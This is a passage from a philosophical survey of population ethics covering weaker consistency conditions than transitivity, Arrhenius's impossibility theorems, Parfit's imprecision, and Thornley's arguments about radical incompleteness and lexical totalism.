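We don't have to choose between full transitivity and no structure at all. Bossert (2008), in *Suzumura Consistency*, compares it with three weaker conditions, one of which is due to the economist Kotaro Suzumura:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Suzumura consistency | A cycle of "at least as good as" never includes a "better than" |
| Quasi-transitivity | If u is better than v and v is better than w, then u is better than w |
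| Acyclicity | "Better than" never forms a cycle |

Transitivity implies Suzumura consistency and quasi-transitivity, and each of these implies acyclicity. Neither Suzumura consistency nor quasi-transitivity implies the other.

Acyclicity is the weakest of these conditions. Sakamoto notes that it is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that every finite set of options contains at least one that is not worse than any other. The three judgements about mere addition together violate acyclicity, so accepting them all means giving up even this guarantee.

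The idea that adding a person is neutral shows how the conditions differ. Suppose (50, 10) and (50, 20) are both exactly as good as (50), and (50, 20) is better than (50, 10). Transitivity rules this out because it allows only one critical level. The three judgements satisfy quasi-transitivity and acyclicity, since only one of them is a judgement of betterness. But they violate Suzumura consistency, because (50, 10) is at least as good as (50), which is at least as good as (50, 20), which is better than (50, 10).

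A planner who makes these judgements and is willing to exchange equally good histories can be exploited by a different money pump. The planner can exchange (50, 20) for (50), then exchange (50) for (50, 10), and finally pay to return to (50, 20). Bossert describes Suzumura consistency as exactly what prevents this kind of exploitation. The planner could also avoid it by refusing to exchange equally good histories.

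Anyone who holds that neutral additions don't change the effect of other gains and losses must give up acyclicity as well. On this view, (50.1, 10) is better than (50), and (50) is better than (49.9, 20). But (49.9, 20) is better than (50.1, 10), because it has a higher total and less inequality.

Suzumura consistency can differ from transitivity only if the ranking is incomplete. Suppose the ranking is complete, u is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as w. If u were not at least as good as w, then w would be better than u. Suzumura consistency rules out this cycle, so u must be at least as good as w.

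The earlier proof shows that a ranking can't avoid the repugnant conclusion if every added life above zero is an improvement. It requires transitivity but not completeness. Bossert shows that the conflict disappears if we replace transitivity with Suzumura consistency and also give up completeness.

Bossert's example ranks populations of the same size by the sum of transformed utilities, using a transformation that gives priority to the worse off. It ranks populations of different sizes only when one results from adding a single person to the other. The larger population is better if the added person's utility is positive and worse if it is negative.

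The earlier steps from (10, 10) to forty-two people at 1 are still improvements if we add the new people one at a time. But the final population is not better than (10, 10), because the two populations' sizes differ by more than one. No chain of improvements can return to its starting point, because each improvement increases the sum of transformed utilities.

This ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion only because it is not transitive. Each history in the series is worse than the next, but the first is not worse than the last. If all the histories are available, the last one, with forty-two people at welfare level 1, is the only one that is not worse than some other. Someone who never chooses a history that is worse than an available alternative must therefore choose it.

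Bossert also reports Suzumura's theorem that a relation satisfies this consistency condition exactly when we can extend it to a complete, transitive ordering without reversing or weakening any of its judgements. In this example, every such ordering ranks the forty-two people at 1 above (10, 10).

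## Do the paradoxes disappear if completeness or transitivity is given up?

Bossert's ranking gives up both completeness and transitivity, but anyone who follows it and avoids worse options still ends up with the forty-two people at welfare level 1. Other rankings might do better, but their hardest test is a group of impossibility theorems by Arrhenius. Each theorem shows that no ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people find compelling.

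### What Arrhenius's theorems assume

Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves the sixth and most demanding of these theorems. The ranking has to be reflexive and transitive but not complete, so giving up completeness isn't enough to escape. There are five conditions:

- *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same utility, which is higher than anyone's in the second, then the first is better.
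- *General Non-Extreme Priority*: raising enough people from very low positive utility to very high utility makes up for a slight loss to one person.
- *Non-Elitism*: raising enough of the worst-off people makes up for a slight loss to one of the best off, if they all end up at the same level.
- *Weak Non-Sadism*: there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding those bad lives.
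- *Weak Quality Addition*: there is some number of terrible lives such that, for any existing population, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives and any number of lives barely worth living.

(The 2011 paper lets the number of terrible lives depend on the existing population. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, notes that the proof needs the stronger version given here.)

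The last condition is meant to appeal even to people who accept the repugnant conclusion. It rules out the *very repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, a population made up of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living is better than the excellent one. Total utilitarianism implies this too. For example, ten people at 100 have a total of 1,000, while ten people at −100 and 2,001 people at 1 have a total of 1,001.

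The conditions conflict because, for suitable numbers a, k and N, they rank four histories in a circle:

1. a people at 100 and k people at −100 are at least as good as N people at 3. This follows from repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority and Weak Quality Addition.
2. N people at 3 are better than N people at 2, by Egalitarian Dominance.
3. N people at 2 are at least as good as a people at 100 and N − a people at 1, by repeated use of Non-Elitism.
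4. a people at 100 and N − a people at 1 are at least as good as a people at 100 and k people at −100, by Weak Non-Sadism.

By transitivity, the first history is better than itself.

Total utilitarianism violates Weak Quality Addition, and critical-level utilitarianism with a positive level violates Weak Non-Sadism. The critical band [0, 30] violates both. At a critical level of 0, enough people at welfare level 1 outweigh any given number of excellent lives, and at a critical level of 30, enough people at welfare level 1 are worse than any given number of terrible lives. The band leaves these pairs unranked, which is a milder fault than ranking them wrongly, but the conditions require it to rank them. Another of Sakamoto's theorems, about the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, also holds for incomplete rankings.

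### What happens when we choose from a cycle?

Without transitivity, the four comparisons are consistent. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* argues that this doesn't help much, using the simpler mere addition paradox. Here are the three histories from that paradox and one more:

| History | People and utilities |
|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 50 |
| A+ | 10 people at 51 and 1,000 at 1 |
| C | 1,010 people at 2 |
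| D | 1,010 people at 3 |

A, A+ and C form a cycle, so none of them is best. Every choice among them is therefore wrong under *act-consequentialism*, which permits only acts with the best available outcomes.

If we revised the theory so that an act is wrong only if some available alternative is right, some clearly wrong acts would not count as wrong. Suppose we could also choose a history in which 1,010 people have terrible lives. Under the revised theory, this choice would not be wrong, because there is still no right option.

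Arrhenius also proves that no ranking can satisfy the three principles behind the paradox together with *Maximality*, the requirement that every set of options contains at least one that is not worse than any other. The proof doesn't use transitivity, and it allows the ranking of two histories to depend on what else is available, as Handfield proposed. Such dependence avoids the result only if we deny that the three principles hold whatever the other options are.

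### Can we avoid ranking histories at all?

David Boonin suggested that the paradox might be easier to solve if we asked only which history we ought to choose. Suppose that when only two options are available, we may choose A+ over A, must choose C over A+, and must choose A over C. Suppose also that when all three are available, we must choose A. These judgements are consistent unless some principle connects what we may choose from two options with what we may choose from three.

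Gregory Kavka proposed the principle that if we may choose x over y, and y over z, then we may choose x when all three are available. Parfit gives a counterexample. If a woman can either have a child with a mild disability or have no child, both options may be permissible. If she can either have no child or have the same child without the disability, it may also be permissible to have no child. But if all three options are available, it seems wrong to have the child with the disability.

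Arrhenius avoids Kavka's principle by using conditions that apply whatever else is available. Suppose you could help either George or Tony with gardening on Sunday, and there is no reason to favour either. If it would be wrong to help Tony, perhaps because you have promised to help your aunt, it would also be wrong to help George. Three of the four conditions have this form:

- *Normative Egalitarian Dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, then it is wrong to choose the second when the first is available.
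- *Normative Non-Anti-Egalitarianism*: if it is wrong to choose a perfectly equal population, then it is also wrong to choose an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.
- *Normative Dominance Addition*: if it is wrong to choose a population that makes everyone in another population better off and adds lives worth living, then it is also wrong to choose that other population.
- *Normative Quality*: for at least one equal population of excellent lives, if it is wrong to choose that population, then it is also wrong to choose any population of lives barely worth living.

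Now suppose that A, A+, C and D are all available, and that A is excellent enough for the last condition to apply.

1. Choosing C is wrong, because everyone in D is better off.
2. Choosing A+ is therefore wrong, because C is equal and has a higher average.
3. Choosing A is therefore wrong, because A+ makes the people in A better off and adds a thousand lives worth living.
4. Choosing D is therefore wrong, by Normative Quality.

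Every choice is wrong, although we have never said that one history is better than another.

Step 3 is the weakest. Suppose a parent can choose between (50), (51, 10) and (51, 30), where the second number is the same possible child's utility. It seems wrong to choose (51, 10), because the child could have had a much better life. Normative Dominance Addition then makes it wrong to choose (50) too, so the parent must have the child. But the objection to (51, 10) was about how the child would be treated, and in (50) there is no child to be treated badly. If the thousand people at 1 in A+ would also exist in D, we can object to step 3 in the same way.

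Arrhenius concedes that Dominance Addition is questionable, perhaps more so when it is about choice. We can replace it with two conditions that are harder to deny. One implies that it is wrong to add a certain number of horrible lives when we could add some number of good ones. The other implies that it is wrong to give one person a very small benefit when we could give a vast number of people a very large one. Arrhenius reports that these two conditions still conflict with Normative Egalitarian Dominance together with a version of Quality and a weaker condition about equality.

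### Must some choice always be permissible?

The contradiction also depends on Arrhenius's requirement that we can always avoid acting wrongly, which comes from Jan Österberg and is called *Separate Satisfiability*.

Someone who has to choose among A, A+, C and D may have done nothing wrong to get into that position. This makes their choice different from a case of conflicting promises, which may seem to be a counterexample. Someone who has promised to be in two places at once will break a promise whatever they do, but they could have avoided the conflict by not making both promises.

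The requirement is less secure when there are infinitely many options. If we could create any number of happy people, total utilitarianism would rank every choice below some other, although it is complete and transitive. An act-consequentialist would have to call every choice wrong. But this happens only because there is no largest number of people we could create, and a choice among four histories has no similar feature. It is much harder to accept that all four choices are wrong, so I would give up one of the other conditions first.

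### A series of small steps

In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield (2013) argues that intransitive betterness very likely leads to scepticism about practical reason, and suggests that rational people may instead regard some options as incommensurate. A further question is whether leaving pairs unranked would be enough to block the steps that lead to the repugnant conclusion.

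Suppose we start with ten people at 100. At each step, we multiply the number of people by ten and lower everyone's utility by 1:

| Steps taken | People | Utility of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 98 |
| 99 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 |

A principle called *Quantity* implies that enough extra people make up for any slight loss in quality of life. So in a sequence where each population has a slightly lower quality of life but enough extra people, each is better than the one before. By transitivity, the last is then better than the first, which is the repugnant conclusion.

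Now suppose the ranking is complete and some number of people at welfare level 100 is at least as good as any number at level 1. Then Quantity must fail at some level. If it fails at 60, for example, some number of people at 60 is at least as good as any number at 59.

If we accept existence independence, even one person at 60 must be at least as good as any number at 59. Suppose instead that a million people at 59 were better than one person at 60. By replacing people at 60 one by one, each with a million at 59, we could show that two million at 59 were better than two at 60, three million better than three, and so on. No number of people at 60 would then be at least as good as every number at 59.

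Even if we make the steps so small that each adds perhaps one second of pain, there must still be a step at which that second outweighs any gain in numbers.

### Parfit's imprecision

In *Can we avoid the repugnant conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) defends a strong form of the view that no quantity of lesser goods can outweigh the best things in life. To avoid a sharp break in the series, he denies that each population is better than the one before, and claims that some neighbouring populations are only "imprecisely equally good", which is one way of being unranked.

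*Not worse than* is not a transitive relation. Being a doctor may be no worse for you than being a writer, and being a slightly less successful writer may be no worse than being a doctor. But being the less successful writer is worse than being the more successful one. In the same way, each population in the series might be no worse than the one before, even though the last is worse than the first. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) develop this reply by arguing that some of the populations are merely "almost better" than their predecessors.

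Parfit attributes the imprecision to a conflict between the quality of lives and the quantity of well-being. As the series goes on, people lose art, science and deep friendships, but total well-being increases. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* objects that we can reach the repugnant conclusion by steps that need not involve this conflict.

One of these steps starts with some people at 101 and others at 95, and brings everyone to 99. Parfit admits that it is hard to deny this is an improvement, but he finds the repugnant conclusion even harder to believe. Arrhenius replies that the best things in life may be the same in both histories, with only the pains shared more equally. The step would then increase equality and total well-being without any loss of quality.

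The best things might even survive to the end of the series, since someone could have sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of suffering so severe that the whole life is barely worth living. Parfit calls a population of such lives "Roller-Coaster Z" and contrasts it with "Drab Z", where people have only Muzak and potatoes. If everyone in Drab Z is slightly better off than everyone in an equally large Roller-Coaster Z, then Drab Z is better by Egalitarian Dominance. So if we can rank Roller-Coaster Z above the excellent lives despite imprecision, we can rank Drab Z above them too.

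### How far must the incompleteness go?

Even if some pairs are unranked, the break in the series is unusual. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) examine this way of saving transitivity in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, and Thornley (2023) explains their result in *Papers in Population Ethics* as follows. One person at welfare level 59 is worse than one at 60. With enough people at 59, the two populations become unranked. But however many more people we add at 59, that population never becomes better than the one at 60, because otherwise the series would continue to the repugnant conclusion. Thornley calls this *radical* incompleteness.

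Ordinary cases of incomparability are different. Suppose one job requires 40 hours a week and another requires 39 hours and 59 minutes. At the same salary, the 40-hour job is worse. Raising its salary might make the two jobs hard to compare, but a large enough raise would make it the better job.

We might instead say that there is a sharp break but that its location is vague. *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas 2021) argues that vagueness is often the most natural diagnosis of such series. Handfield and Rabinowicz reply that, even if we can't determine which life it is, it is still hard to believe that one life is better than any number of slightly worse ones.

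Thornley argues that *Archimedean* rankings have a similar problem, so this may not be a good reason to accept the repugnant conclusion. In these rankings, any given population is worse than some number of good lives and better than some number of bad lives. A life is good here if adding it makes a history better, and bad if adding it makes a history worse. Total utilitarianism, critical-level views and critical-band views are all Archimedean.

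If an Archimedean ranking is complete, it has a sharp break between good lives and the rest. In a long, turbulent life whose joys only just outweigh its sorrows, one more second of pain can make the life no longer good. A single life without that second is then better than any number of lives with it.

If the ranking is incomplete, there can be a range of lives between the good and the bad whose addition yields a population unranked against the original. But Thornley assumes that slight changes don't usually make unranked histories comparable, and proves that the incompleteness must then be radical and symmetric: for any heaven and any hell, some population is neither worse than the heaven nor better than the hell.

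The critical band [0, 30] shows how this happens:

| History | Value at c = 0 | Value at c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven: 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| 8,667 people at 15 | 130,005 | −130,005 |
| Hell: 1,000 people at −100 | −100,000 | −130,000 |

The middle population has a higher value than heaven at a critical level of 0, so it isn't worse than heaven. It has a lower value than hell at a critical level of 30, so it isn't better than hell.

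Thornley's general proof starts with a group of people in the unranked range and the empty population, which are unranked against each other. We raise one person's welfare slightly, then add enough people in the unranked range to the second population to keep the two unranked. We repeat this until the first group is better than heaven. If we lower welfare instead, we can make the first group worse than hell. The larger of the two added populations is unranked against both the raised group and the lowered group, so by transitivity it is neither worse than heaven nor better than hell.

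This is less surprising if, as Gustafsson holds, lives in this range are "undistinguished", because such lives can offset both good and bad. But it is harder to accept that many middling lives could offset the difference between a wonderful outcome and a terrible one than that one new life could offset a loss of 5.

Thornley concludes that the break in the series gives little reason to prefer an Archimedean ranking. I think this is too quick when the ranking is complete. Under total utilitarianism, one person at welfare 0.001 is better than any number at 0, but only by 0.001, so a loss of 0.001 to anyone else would cancel the advantage. But if no quantity of lesser goods can outweigh the best things in life, nothing below the break can cancel the advantage of what lies above it.

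### Are the steps really small?

Arrhenius's theorems assume that a finite series of slight differences connects any two levels of well-being. Arrhenius argues that it doesn't matter if there is always another level between any two, because we can select a series of levels that are as close together as we like. But Thornley points out that some levels might be too far apart for any finite number of slight differences to connect them.

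Thornley illustrates this with an example from Roger Crisp. A soul in heaven can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster, which has mild, constant pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. Each extra day seems to improve the oyster's life by the same slight amount, yet many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

*Lexical totalism* represents each life by two numbers, one for higher goods such as love, autonomy and meaning, and one for lower goods such as sensual pleasure. It adds up each number across the population and ranks populations by their total higher goods, using total lower goods only to break ties. If Haydn's life is (5, 0) and an oyster's is (0, 100), then one Haydn is better than any number of oysters.

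This ranking is complete and transitive, satisfies existence independence, and avoids the repugnant conclusion if lives barely worth living contain no higher goods. It also satisfies all five conditions of Arrhenius's sixth theorem. A slight loss affects only lower goods, so General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism never require giving up higher goods. The earlier framework excludes this ranking because it measures each person's utility with a single real number and requires continuity.

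Thornley reports that the ranking also satisfies the conditions of the first, fourth and fifth theorems. The second and third theorems also require that, for any number of people at a high level, we can improve a history by lowering their level and slightly raising that of enough others, so that everyone is equal. Lexical totalism rejects this requirement. We might reject it too if it meant replacing lives like Haydn's with those of hundred-year oysters so that enough ninety-nine-year oysters could live one year longer.

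Critics can object that love and autonomy come in degrees, so a slight loss of either should reduce well-being only slightly. Thornley mentions several replies. Nebel suggests that what matters most may be whether a life is meaningful at all, rather than how meaningful it is. Griffin and Carlson suggest that a very good life may need a combination of goods, so that losing any one of them makes a large difference. But the loss might still depend on one extra second of pain, so the earlier problem about the break in the series remains.

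### Restoring the theorems with risk

Thornley closes the gap by replacing a slight loss with a slight increase in the risk of a large loss. The new version of Non-Elitism requires only that raising the welfare of enough of the worst-off people makes up for some small increase in the risk that one of the best-off people drops to the next level.

For example, suppose that giving fifty oysters an extra year makes up for each additional one-in-a-thousand chance that Haydn's life becomes an oyster's. After a thousand such steps, fifty thousand oysters have an extra year and Haydn's life is certain to become an oyster's. By transitivity, this outcome is at least as good as the original history. Small steps in probability can therefore take us from Haydn's life to an oyster's, even though no series of slight losses could.

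The chance at each step can be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Thornley calculates that if a coin with this chance of heads had been tossed a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the probability of any heads would still be below 10⁻⁷³. General Non-Extreme Priority has a similar version with risk. No transitive ranking of lotteries over populations, complete or not, satisfies these two new conditions together with the other three.

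A lexical totalist who ranks lotteries by the expected amount of each good can accept the new version of General Non-Extreme Priority, because raising enough people to very high utility adds higher goods. But they must reject the new version of Non-Elitism. On this view, even a tiny increase in the chance of losing higher goods outweighs any quantity of lower goods. Almost everything we do slightly changes someone's chance of love or autonomy, so lower goods would hardly ever affect what we should choose.
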